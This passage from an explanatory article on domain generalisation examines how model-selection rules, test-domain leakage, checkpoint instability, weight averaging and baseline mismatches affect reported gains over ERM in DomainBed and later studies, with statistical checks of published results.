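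Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked how far the scores in DomainBed are from the best achievable. For MMDG-Bench, the model trained on the test domain gives a rough ceiling, and on HAC it scores 22 points higher than the best specialised method. Training on the other domains alone may not be able to close all of that gap, because a model that has seen cartoons can use features peculiar to cartoons. Still, CLIP, pretrained on images and captions from the web, reached 91.1% on HAC without training on any of its domains.

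### Recognising activities from a phone

The largest of these comparisons supports DomainBed's conclusion about training objectives. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran 410,400 experiments with models that had to recognise activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs from three seconds of phone motion-sensor data. The held-out domain was an entire dataset with different people and devices in one set of tests, and a position on the body, such as the shin or upper arm, with the same people and device in the other.

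Napoli and Borin compared ERM with twelve other training objectives on four network architectures. None of the twelve significantly beat ERM on average in either set of tests, and several did significantly worse on new datasets. The closest competitor, ERM++, scored 0.8 points higher than ERM on new datasets. ERM++ refines ERM by first training the classifier alone and later averaging the network's weights over the course of training.

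Changing the network itself helped more. Dynamic domain generalisation (DDG), which lets a network adjust its filters to each input, added 1.4 points on new datasets with ordinary ERM and 2.9 points when combined with ERM++. On new body positions, the best combination also included pretraining on unlabelled sensor data and gained 4.9 points. On one architecture, ERM++ and DDG each lowered accuracy slightly on new positions, but together they raised it by 5.3 points.

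The figures of 2.9 and 4.9 probably overestimate what a new user would gain. Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations (13 objectives, five ways of initialising the network and four versions of its architecture) by accuracy on the test domains, so some of the top combination's lead is due to luck. The gains also depended heavily on the architecture. ERM++ with DDG raised a transformer from 63.0% to 72.5% on new datasets, but most of that improvement made up for a weak starting point, since a convolutional network already scored 70.8% with plain ERM.

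Napoli and Borin also examined how much accuracy they lost by choosing models without test data. They saved 100 checkpoints during each run and compared the one that did best on the training domains with the one that did best on the test domain. For the leading combinations of all three kinds of component, choosing by training domains gave gains over ERM of 2.3 points on new datasets and 2.0 on new body positions. Choosing by the test domain raised those gains to 4.3 and 7.6 points. These larger figures are upper limits, because they used the same test data to choose the checkpoint and to score it.

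## Selecting a model without seeing the test domain

Napoli and Borin's gains over ERM were much larger when they chose checkpoints by accuracy on the test domain, but a user without labelled test data cannot do this. A domain-generalisation score therefore depends on the selection rule as well as the training method.

In ordinary supervised learning, the validation set comes from the same distribution as the test set, so the model with the best validation accuracy is usually among the best on the test set. In domain generalisation, no validation data from the test domain is available. Someone who has trained 20 networks on images from three cameras has to guess which one will do best on images from a fourth. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no rule using only training-domain data can always pick the best network,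 because if two networks disagree on even one image, each could be the better choice for some possible test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that selection is part of the learning problem, because every selection rule assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data. They recommend that whoever proposes a method specify how to select its hyperparameters, and they regard a method without such a rule as incomplete. They also recommend that researchers who select with test-domain data label the results as oracle results and state how they limited access to those data, because with unlimited access they could train on the test domain. An oracle score for a new method is not comparable with a score for ERM tuned without test-domain data.

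### Three rules and their assumptions

Suppose the training domains are cameras A, B and C, and the test domain is camera D. DomainBed's three selection rules make different use of the larger (80%) and smaller (20%) parts of each camera's images:

1. **Training-domain validation.** Train a model with each hyperparameter setting on the larger parts of A, B and C. Choose the model with the best accuracy on their smaller parts. This assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions.
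2. **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** For each setting, train three extra models, each without one of the training cameras. Test each model on the camera it has not seen and average the three accuracies. Choose the setting with the best average and use the model trained with it on all three cameras. This assumes that all four cameras come from one distribution over domains, so that success at an unseen training camera predicts success at D.
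3. **Oracle selection.** Train as in training-domain validation, but choose the model with the best accuracy on the smaller part of D. This needs no assumption about how D resembles the other cameras, but it does need labelled images from D. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

The reported accuracy always comes from the larger part of D.

The rules also differ in whether they allow early stopping. DomainBed records accuracy at intervals during each run. In Facebook's *model_selection.py*, both rules that use no test data select the hyperparameters and the training step together, while the oracle rule uses only the last checkpoint of each run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz added this restriction to limit access to the test domain, after finding that a smaller oracle set made the results too variable. An oracle score is therefore not an upper bound on scores from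 the other rules. On DomainNet, IRM scored 28.0% with oracle selection and 33.9% with training-domain validation, though the difference could be due to chance, given standard errors of 5.1 and 2.8 points.

The next table shows how the rule affects ERM.

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
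| Training-domain validation | 51.5 | 98.0 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 36.7 | 97.7 | 77.2 | 83.0 | 65.7 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 63.2 |
| Oracle selection | 57.8 | 97.8 | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 68.7 |

ERM's average accuracy varies by 5.5 points across the three model-selection methods, about six times CORAL's lead over ERM under training-domain validation. Most of the variation comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. On four of the seven datasets, ERM's three scores are within a point of each other.

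### What the rules select on Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the domain, while a predictor that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every domain. The per-domain scores in the appendix of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz show where the model-selection rules give different results.

| Method and selection rule | Test domain 90% | Test domain 80% | Test domain 10% | Average |
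|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training-domain validation | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| ERM, leave-one-domain-out validation | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| ERM, oracle selection | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| IRM, training-domain validation | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| IRM, leave-one-domain-out validation | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| IRM, oracle selection | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |

Training-domain validation and oracle selection differ only when the 10% domain is the test domain. The validation images then come from the 90% and 80% domains, where a model that classifies by colour scores 85% on average and one that classifies by shape scores 75%. If IRM learns the shape rule under some hyperparameter setting, training-domain validation will select a model that uses colour instead.

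The scores suggest that this happened. All the rules select from the same 20 runs. On the 10% domain, the IRM models selected by the oracle averaged 58.5% accuracy, while those selected by training-domain validation averaged 10.2%. IRM's tie with ERM on this dataset therefore reflects the selection rule more than IRM's training objective.

However, a higher oracle score does not prove that a model uses shape. The two labels are about equally common, so a network that has learned nothing scores about 50% on the 10% domain. MMD rose from 9.9% with training-domain validation to 50.6% with the oracle, about what random guessing would achieve. IRM's 58.5%, with a standard error of 3.3, is somewhat better than guessing but far below the 75% that a model could reach using shape alone.

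Leave-one-domain-out validation has a different problem. Colored MNIST has only two training domains for each test domain, so each extra model trains on one domain and faces the other. Within any single domain, colour is a better guide than shape. In the 10% domain a network can predict the opposite of what colour indicates and be right 90% of the time. The folds for a fully trained ERM model should work out as follows:

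- **Test domain 90%.** A model trained on the 80% domain follows colour and scores 10% on the 10% domain. A model trained on the 10% domain learns the reversed rule and scores 20% on the 80% domain. The average is 15%.
- **Test domain 80%.** A model trained on the 90% domain scores 10% on the 10% domain, and a model trained on the 10% domain scores 10% on the 90% domain. The average is 10%.
- **Test domain 10%.** A model trained on the 90% domain scores 80% on the 80% domain, and a model trained on the 80% domain scores 90% on the 90% domain. The average is 85%.

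In the first two cases, a network that has barely begun to train does much better in validation, scoring about 50%. The rule can pick such a network because it chooses the training step as well as the hyperparameters. The final score then comes from the same step of the run on both training domains, and should also be about 50%. In the third case, the rule picks a model that follows colour, which scores 10% on the test domain. The predicted average is $(50+50+10)/3=36.7\%$, exactly ERM's score.

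The selection rule therefore discards good models. With the 90% or 80% domain held out, ERM learns the shape rule from the two training domains and scores about 72%. It would not learn that rule from either one alone, so the fold scores don't reflect this.

Training on a single domain in each fold also disables the methods under test. V-REx has no differences in risk to penalise, CORAL and MMD have no pairs of domains to match, and Group DRO has only one group. IRM's constraint has no effect because the best predictor for that domain automatically satisfies it. IRM's slightly higher average under this rule is probably due to luck. Its score of 23.1% on the 10% domain has a standard error of 10.7, which is consistent with two repetitions near 10% and one near 50%, the accuracy of an untrained network.

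### The dispute over holding out training domains

Across seven datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that all fourteen methods had higher average accuracy with training-domain validation than with leave-one-domain-out validation, by 3.2 points on average. Much of that lead comes from Colored MNIST, where holding out a validation domain leaves only one domain for training. Over the other six datasets, the lead averages 1.3 points, and Group DRO does equally well under both kinds of validation.

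Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, later retitled *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that domains are independent draws from one distribution over domains. For $n$ training domains with $m$ examples each, and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-2\delta$

$$L(f)\le \hat L(f)+2\mathcal R_{mn}+2\mathcal R_{n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

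for every model $f$ in the class. $L(f)$ is the expected loss on a new domain and $\hat L(f)$ the average training loss. $\mathcal R_{mn}$ and $\mathcal R_n$ measure the complexity of the class, roughly how well its models could fit random labels. Bounds for ordinary learning have only the terms that shrink with the number of examples. The terms in $n$ shrink only with more domains, so the risk of overfitting is greater, and Li and colleagues infer that models for new domains need stronger regularisation. Validation on held-out domains can detect this need, while validation on familiar domains gives too optimistic a picture.

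The bound motivates this advice but guarantees nothing for a dataset like PACS, because with three training domains and $\delta=0.05$ its last term alone is 2.35, and the loss cannot exceed 1.

Li and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence. They trained linear classifiers on fixed features from DINO, a family of networks pretrained on unlabelled images. A linear classifier has one main setting, a constant $C$ that controls how much the training loss counts relative to the size of the weights, so they could try 21 values over a very wide range. The table gives test-domain accuracy with the larger DINO network. SVIRO consists of synthetic pictures of the back seats of ten car models, with each car model treated as a domain.

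| Dataset | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Training-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 74.3 | 70.6 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Office-Home | 73.6 | 73.1 |
| SVIRO | 97.2 | 95.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4 | 38.8 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation did better in eight of eleven comparisons, counting those with a smaller DINO network and on Rotated MNIST, and was never more than 0.2 points behind. On Terra Incognita, training-domain validation selected a $C$ about 250 times larger, which means much weaker regularisation. The dataset's near-duplicate frames may be partly responsible, because with a random split they raise the validation score of a classifier that memorises individual images.

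Li and colleagues attribute DomainBed's contrary result to its coarse search, arguing that 20 settings and three repetitions are far too few to tune a deep network reliably. A larger search by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz partly tests this explanation. With 100 settings for ERM on PACS, training-domain validation scored 85.2% and leave-one-domain-out validation 84.4%, compared with 85.5% and 83.0% in the standard search. The gap narrowed from 2.5 points to 0.8, as Li and colleagues would predict, but training-domain validation still scored higher. The narrowing is uncertain because standard errors on single domains were as high as 2.1 points.

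A more recent study, Zaveri's *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026), searched more finely and tested its rule on fresh datasets. It trained the last block of a pretrained ResNet-18 with 64 settings and applied every selection rule to the same 64. On VLCS and Office-Home, the setting chosen by training-domain validation scored an average of 0.94 points below the best setting on the test domain, compared with 2.06 points for leave-one-domain-out validation. Which rule ranked the settings better overall depended on the dataset. Leave-one-domain-out scores had a rank correlation with test accuracy of 0.98 on Office-Home and 0.67 on VLCS, compared with 0.94 and 0.81 for training-domain scores.

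Zaveri then designed a combined rule. It keeps the 16 settings with the best training-domain validation scores and picks the one with the highest

$$R(c)=\operatorname{mean}_e A_e(c)-\operatorname{SD}_e A_e(c).$$

$A_e(c)$ is the accuracy on training domain $e$ of a model trained with setting $c$ on the other training domains, so the rule penalises settings that do well on some domains and badly on others. Zaveri fixed the rule before running anything on Terra Incognita or SVIRO. Across their 14 test domains, it beat training-domain validation by an average of 0.097 points, with the datasets weighted equally and a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. All 14 chosen settings had a better value of $R(c)$ than the settings they replaced, but only five did better on the test domain and nine did worse.

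Li and colleagues found some of their largest gains on these two datasets. One possible reason for the difference is that the shortlist may have excluded the strongly regularised settings that leave-one-domain-out validation would have chosen. The networks also trained for only 200 steps, which limits overfitting. Zaveri points to another difficulty with holding out domains. With three training domains, each validation model trains on two, so the rule finds the best setting for a smaller and less varied training set than the final model's.

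Two other recent studies show that either approach can pass over better models. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests models on unseen combinations of familiar attributes. It reports that in-distribution validation usually selects better models than validation on a held-out combination, but its choices still score 9.26 points below the oracle's on average. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) selected models for coloured digits by accuracy on a held-out training domain and passed over others with higher test accuracy.

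The evidence favours validating on held-out training domains when the model is a linear classifier on fixed features. Nobody has shown a reliable advantage for fine-tuned networks, and leave-one-domain-out validation requires several times as much training. It is especially risky with only two training domains, as results on Colored MNIST show.

### How test data leak into the search

A researcher can follow training-domain validation exactly and still benefit from test data. Suppose sketches are the test domain in PACS, and early experiments show that a penalty weight near 10 gives the best accuracy on them. The researcher sets the search range to 5–20 and then runs DomainBed's procedure. No labelled sketches are used in the final search, but the researcher has already used them to choose its range.

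In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise DomainBed for still letting researchers customise and narrow the hyperparameter search ranges. They also object that DomainBed tunes hyperparameters separately for each test domain, whereas a deployed model has to handle many unseen domains with one setting. They propose judging each trained model on several test domains, because a setting that happens to suit one of them is less likely to suit them all.

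They tested this on six domains of NICO++ and the six of DomainNet. They divided each dataset into two groups of three domains, trained on one group and tested on the other. For oracle selection, they picked the setting with the highest accuracy averaged over one, two or three test domains. The table shows the advantage of oracle selection over training-domain validation in percentage points.

| Test domains | One at a time | Two together | Three together |
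|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The direction of the change follows from arithmetic. If $a_j(h)$ is the accuracy of setting $h$ on test domain $j$, then for $K$ test domains

$$\max_h \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}a_j(h)\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max_h a_j(h).$$

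One setting for all the domains can never beat the best setting for each, so the experiment's useful result is the size of the reduction, which varies from 35% to 79% with three test domains. The 0.72 points that remain on the first NICO++ split are still close to CORAL's 0.9-point lead over ERM in DomainBed. The experiment measures what an oracle could gain from a given set of runs, not how much test information has influenced the search ranges in published work.

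Using more domains for testing leaves fewer for training, so Yu and colleagues used two test domains at a time for their own rankings on NICO++ and DomainNet, and one for the datasets with only four domains.

Some researchers defend oracle selection. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports oracle scores in its main text, arguing that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target-domain data. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also uses the oracle. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensor data, relies mainly on training-domain validation but also reports oracle results.

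The argument about practice is reasonable, but DomainBed's oracle uses more than a little data. When sketches are the test domain in PACS, it uses about 786 labelled sketches across seven classes. A practitioner with that many would probably train on some of them, which would make the problem one of adaptation. Oracle scores are more useful for diagnosis, as on Colored MNIST, where they show that IRM sometimes produces a better model than the one training-domain validation selects.

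### Unstable checkpoints

Even with the right hyperparameters, the choice of checkpoint matters, because models that perform equally well on the training domains can differ on the test domain. Liu and colleagues examined 540 runs of five methods on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, with 51 checkpoints per run. They tried swapping the checkpoint that had the best validation accuracy for one at most half a point lower, which changed the choice in 264 runs. Accuracy on the test domain fell in 118 runs, and by at least a full point in 76 of those, but the average over all 540 runs barely changed.

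Retraining a model with the same settings but a different random seed also changes its test accuracy. In Zaveri's experiments on Terra Incognita, the standard deviation across seeds was typically 2.3 points. With that much variation, a half-point difference between two selection rules is hard to detect.

Liu and colleagues made their replacements to test a new selection rule. Among checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy, the rule picks the one with the most reliable probabilities on the training domains. It measures reliability by negative log-likelihood, which is large when a model gives the correct label a low probability, and by calibration error, the mismatch between a model's predicted probabilities and how often each label is correct. The rule rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1 among the eligible checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint whose larger value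 is lowest.

On Office-Home and Terra Incognita, the rule improved the average quality of the predicted probabilities on the test domain. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50, so the rule may not improve accuracy. The rule is more useful to someone who acts on a model's confidence, such as a biologist who checks only the low-confidence predictions by hand.

The accuracy requirement is essential because an untrained network can have a low calibration error. Such a network is seldom right among the 65 classes of Office-Home, but it is not confident either. When Liu and colleagues selected by calibration error alone on this dataset, they got the checkpoint from step 0 in about 95% of runs, with a test accuracy of about 2%. Wald and colleagues proposed combining an accuracy threshold with calibration in 2021. Other proposals from 2023 add a measure of how much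 features differ between domains, or build an artificial validation set by mixing images.

### Averaging the weights

Another response to unstable checkpoints is to combine many of them. Cha and colleagues proposed SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) in 2021. It trains a network with ERM and averages the weights $\theta_t$ after every step between a start $t_s$ and an end $t_e$:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t.$$

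Weight averaging begins once the validation loss on the training domains stops falling and ends when it has risen too far, a sign of overfitting. Late in training the weights move around within a region of low loss, and averaging cancels some of this movement. The averaged weights tend to lie in a flat part of the region, where small changes to them hardly affect the loss. The finished model is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than any of its checkpoints.

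SWAD's gains are larger than those of most methods in DomainBed. Yu and colleagues compared ten methods on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet, and SWAD ranked first with every kind of pretraining they tried and also without pretraining. With the usual ResNet-50, SWAD averaged 72.9% and ERM averaged 69.6%. That comparison favours SWAD, because its published DomainNet score came from 15,000 training steps and DomainBed's ERM score came from 5,000. But when Yu and colleagues trained both methods themselves, with the same number of steps and different pretraining, SWAD still led by 3.3 points with a ResNet-50 and by 2.0 points with a vision transformer.

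Ensemble of Averages, proposed in 2022, keeps a running average of the weights in each of several independent runs, starting early in training, and then averages the predictions of the resulting networks. On DomainBed's five datasets other than the digits, it scored 68.0% with a ResNet-50, about four points above ERM without averaging. Averaging the weights also makes validation accuracy on the training domains a better guide to which checkpoint will do well on the test domain. Unlike SWAD, the method requires training, storing and running several networks.

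Averaging checkpoints may help more than choosing a better one. In a separate set of 180 runs on Office-Home, Liu and colleagues averaged checkpoints saved every 100 steps, a rough version of SWAD. The averaged networks scored 62.62%, compared with 60.97% for their selection rule. The averaged networks' predicted probabilities were also more reliable.

Neither averaging method is designed to find features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. SWAD still uses validation loss on the training domains to choose which weights to average. When the 10% domain of Colored MNIST is the test domain, that loss is lowest for networks that classify by colour, and averaging their weights would most likely produce another network that does the same.

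## Judging whether a reported gain is real

SWAD still beat ERM when Yu and colleagues trained both methods themselves. Few new methods get such a check, so readers usually have to judge a gain from the paper that reports it. These papers often cite DomainBed's protocol, but their experiments can differ a great deal.

### What has to match

A gain over ERM is good evidence for a new method only if both methods had the same:

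1. backbone, starting from the same pretrained weights;
2. data augmentation;
3. selection rule;
4. search budget, which includes the number of hyperparameter settings, the ranges they come from and the length of training;
5. datasets, in the same versions;
6. code, which usually means that the researchers reran ERM and did not copy its score from an earlier paper.

Three papers from 2025 show how much these details matter. All three cite DomainBed and report an average lead over ERM of at least three points. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* introduces POGM, which combines the gradients from the training domains into an update that suits all of them. *DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for network weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Its method does this for each training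 domain separately. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) proposes GENIE, an optimiser that keeps a few weights from dominating the updates.

| Method | Selection rule | Source of the ERM scores | Datasets | Method's average | ERM's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POGM | Oracle | Same as DomainBed's oracle results | 7 | 71.7 | 68.7 |
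| DGSAM | Training-domain validation | An earlier paper | 5 | 67.2 | 63.8 |
| GENIE | Training-domain validation | An earlier paper | 5 | 66.9 | 63.3 |

The averages in different rows are not comparable because they cover different datasets. In DomainBed, ERM with training-domain validation averages 66.6% on all seven datasets, 63.3% without the two digit datasets, and 68.9% without those two and DomainNet.

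POGM's lead depends heavily on the selection rule. Its main results use oracle selection, but the paper also reports scores under both oracle selection and training-domain validation for some runs that vary one hyperparameter at a time. In the run that scored highest under training-domain validation, POGM averaged 66.9% with that rule and 70.5% with the oracle. ERM's scores in DomainBed are 66.6% and 68.7%, so POGM leads by 0.3 points with training-domain validation and 1.8 with the oracle. A full search might improve on these runs, but someone without labelled test data should not expect a gain of three points.

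The size of the search also matters more with an oracle. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 100 settings for ERM on PACS instead of 20, its oracle score rose from 86.7% to 88.0%, while its score with training-domain validation did not improve. POGM's 88.4% on PACS is 1.7 points above ERM's oracle score with 20 settings and 0.4 points above its oracle score with 100.

The POGM paper is unclear about which network it used and how many times it repeated its experiments. Its appendix lists a ResNet-18 for PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, but the main text mentions a ResNet-50 for the realistic datasets. The main text also gives three repetitions, while the appendix gives two. ERM does much worse on PACS with a ResNet-18 than with a ResNet-50. If POGM used the smaller network, comparing it with DomainBed's main ERM results understates its gain.

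Song and colleagues describe holding out one domain for testing and choosing the model on validation sets from the training domains. This is training-domain validation, although they call their procedure leave-one-out cross-validation, which sounds like leave-one-domain-out validation. DGSAM's scores are therefore best compared with DomainBed's results for training-domain validation.

Song and colleagues took their baseline scores from earlier papers. ERM's scores on the four PACS domains are identical to DomainBed's, so they probably come from DomainBed's hyperparameter search. That search draws learning rates from 0.00001 to about 0.0003 on a logarithmic scale. Song and colleagues tried only four values, up to 0.00005, and more than half of DomainBed's draws are above that. Both searches try 20 settings, but 20 draws from a narrow, well-chosen range are more likely to include a good setting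 than 20 from a wide one. Each training step on PACS also takes 0.17 seconds with DGSAM and 0.11 with ERM, so training both for the same number of steps gives DGSAM more computation. Some of DGSAM's 3.4-point lead may therefore come from tuning and computation.

Cho and colleagues compare their method, GENIE, with both copied and rerun baselines, whose scores differ. They report three Office-Home scores for ERM trained with Adam, the optimiser that DomainBed uses: 67.6% from a 2023 paper, 66.5% from DomainBed and 63.6% from their own run of 5,000 steps. GENIE scored about 70% each time, so its lead is 2.1, 3.2 or 6.4 points, depending on the baseline.

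A rerun baseline may be poorly tuned, so it is not always a fair comparison. Plain stochastic gradient descent scored 68.5% on Office-Home in the copied results and 51.3% in the 5,000-step rerun. Training length can also reverse a ranking. In the Office-Home reruns, GENIE led SAM by 0.6 points after 5,000 steps and trailed it by 0.9 points after 15,000.

Readers should also check whether a gain is relative or in percentage points. Cho and colleagues write that GENIE outperformed Adam by 5.69%, but this is a relative increase. GENIE averaged 66.9% and Adam 63.3%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points.

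The GENIE experiments with a single training domain show how much scores can vary by chance. With only one domain, CORAL has no pairs of domains to match, so GENIE combined with CORAL should be the same method as GENIE alone. Yet their scores differ by 0.7 to 2.2 points on each of four datasets. Unless the implementations differ in some other way, this is variation between runs of one method.

### Testing a gain against chance

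Each ± figure in DomainBed is a standard error over three repetitions of the whole experiment. If two methods have average accuracies $a$ and $b$ with standard errors $s_a$ and $s_b$, the usual test statistic is

$$t=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}.$$

With three repetitions of each method, $t$ has to exceed about 2.8 for a difference to be significant at the 5% level. On PACS, CORAL scored 86.2 ± 0.3 and ERM 85.5 ± 0.2, so

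$$t=\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.2^2}}\approx 1.9.$$

A difference at least this large would occur about 12% of the time if the methods were equally good. Even allowing for rounding in the published figures, $t$ is below 2.8.

On Office-Home, CORAL scored 68.7 ± 0.3 and ERM 66.5 ± 0.3. This gives a $t$ of about 5.2 and a $p$-value of about 0.007, which looks convincing for a single test. But DomainBed compares 13 methods with ERM on seven datasets, for a total of 91 comparisons. Even if no method differed from ERM, we would expect between four and five of these to have $p$-values below 0.05.

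The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each $p$-value by the number of comparisons. CORAL's $p$-value on Office-Home becomes about 0.6, far from significant. With three repetitions, $t$ would have to be almost 10 for a gain to remain significant. The correction is strict, and its size depends on which comparisons the researcher planned. Someone who had decided in advance to test only CORAL would correct for seven datasets and get a $p$-value just under 0.05. A reader who noticed CORAL because it had the highest average should use the stricter correction or look for the same gain in new experiments.

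Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level. They cannot mean uncorrected tests on single datasets, because CORAL's gain on Office-Home would then be significant. ARM's gain on Colored MNIST would be significant even after correcting for 91 comparisons. ARM scored 56.2 ± 0.2 and ERM 51.5 ± 0.1, which gives a $t$ of about 21 and a corrected $p$-value of about 0.003. But ARM achieved this gain by using colour, which models are supposed to ignore on this dataset, so even a highly significant gain may not be the kind the benchmark is meant to measure.

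The statement follows a claim about average performance, so it is most likely about the averages over all seven datasets. DomainBed's results do not include standard errors for these averages, but one can estimate them by treating the errors on different datasets as independent. CORAL's lead of 0.9 points then has a standard error of about 0.32, which gives a $t$ of about 2.8, at the threshold. With a correction for 13 methods, $t$ would fall well short of the threshold. Nearly two-thirds of the variance behind that standard error comes from a single score, ERM's 46.1 ± 1.8 on Terra Incognita.

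Before using this test on another paper, a reader has to find out what its ± figures mean. In their main results, Song and colleagues report ERM's PACS score as 85.5 ± 0.6, whereas DomainBed reports ± 0.2 from the same four domain scores. They label the 0.6 a standard deviation across trials, but averaging the four domains' standard errors gives 0.6. They also report ± 0.6 for CORAL's PACS score. Using these figures as standard errors would lower $t$ for CORAL's gain from 1.9 to 0.8.

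### What an average can hide

MMD's average in DomainBed is 3.3 points below ERM's, mostly because of DomainNet, where MMD scores 23.4 ± 9.5, which is 17.5 points below ERM. Without DomainNet, MMD's average is only about 0.9 points lower.

Even that gap is not statistically significant, because MMD's three repetitions varied so widely. Scores of 42.4%, 13.9% and 13.9%, for example, would produce this mean and standard error. MMD would then have matched ERM once and failed twice, and no repetition would have scored close to 23.4%. If the individual scores were listed, readers could tell whether a method is consistently worse or sometimes fails to train, two problems that need different fixes.

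A single dataset can change how two methods rank. V-REx scores one point below ERM on the seven-dataset average, but 0.1 points above it when DomainNet is excluded.

The average for a single dataset can mislead in the same way. CORAL's 0.7-point gain on PACS comes from one test domain. It scored 3.6 points higher than ERM on art paintings and 0.3 higher on photographs, but 0.8 lower on cartoons and 0.5 lower on sketches. On Office-Home, CORAL beat ERM on all four domains, by 4.0 points on art, 2.0 on clipart, 0.7 on product pictures and 1.8 on ordinary photographs. That consistency makes the Office-Home gain more credible than the average alone would.

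### A controlled study of feature scaling

Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, ran their own ERM baseline and added control conditions to find out where a difference comes from. They tested a training package called HyperDG, whose design was inspired by curved geometric spaces. For an image from training domain $i$ with features $h_i$, the package trains the classifier on

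$$z_i=\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{c_i}},$$

where $c_i$ is a positive number learned for that domain. It also adds several penalties to the loss. For predictions on the test domain it uses the unscaled features.

They first checked whether the code did what its design intended, and found two problems. A programming error made one penalty zero throughout training. Another penalty was meant to depend on the learned scale, but the scale cancels out:

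$$c_i\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\left\|\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{c_i}}\right\|\right)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\|h_i\|\big).$$

A comparison of accuracies alone would have revealed neither problem.

The experiment had six conditions, four datasets, four test domains per dataset and four random seeds, for a total of 384 runs. All runs used the same ResNet-50 weights, augmentation, data splits and 5,000 training steps, and Gupta and Sethi chose checkpoints by training-domain validation. They fixed the hyperparameters instead of searching over them, so HyperDG might do better with other settings.

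| Condition | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.9 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 47.1 | 70.1 |
| HyperDG code, fixed scales and no penalties | 84.2 | 75.4 | 70.1 | 44.1 | 68.4 |
| Full HyperDG | 84.9 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 44.2 | 68.5 |
| Fixed scales, most penalties kept | 86.1 | 75.8 | 67.8 | 44.2 | 68.5 |
| Separate scales, no penalty on their differences | 85.3 | 76.2 | 68.4 | 43.7 | 68.4 |
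| One scale shared by all training domains | 85.6 | 76.6 | 68.2 | 43.8 | 68.5 |

Full HyperDG scored 1.61 points below ERM on average. It scored lower on every dataset, by 1.01 points on PACS, 0.77 on VLCS, 1.69 on Office-Home and 2.96 on Terra Incognita.

The second row suggests that the learned scaling was not the main cause. With fixed scales and no penalties, HyperDG's code still scored 1.66 points below ERM, and all five conditions that used this code had almost the same average. The code differs from ERM in how it updates the batch normalisation layers, which standardise features using running averages of their mean and variance. ERM passes all 96 images in a step through the network together. HyperDG passes the three domains through separately and then repeats this to record training accuracy, so it updates the running averages six times instead of once. HyperDG also limits the size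 of the gradients.

Gupta and Sethi treat this control as descriptive, and the penalties may still have had effects that cancelled out across datasets. On Office-Home, for example, the full package scored 1.5 points lower than the control. But a difference in code could just as easily have produced a gain, and a researcher without the control would have credited that gain to the new method.

The ERM row also shows how a copied baseline can mislead. ERM scored 70.2% on Office-Home here and 66.5% in DomainBed. Both used a ResNet-50, but the pretrained weights, the treatment of batch normalisation and the hyperparameters differed. HyperDG scored 1.7 points below Gupta and Sethi's own ERM baseline, but it would have appeared to gain 2.0 points if they had copied DomainBed's score.

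### Why four test domains are too few

HyperDG scored lower than ERM on all four datasets but was not significantly worse in the study's main test. Gupta and Sethi used an exact sign-flip test, which assumes that if the methods did not differ, each effect would be equally likely to favour either one. The test works the same way for the four test domains of one dataset and for the study's four dataset averages.

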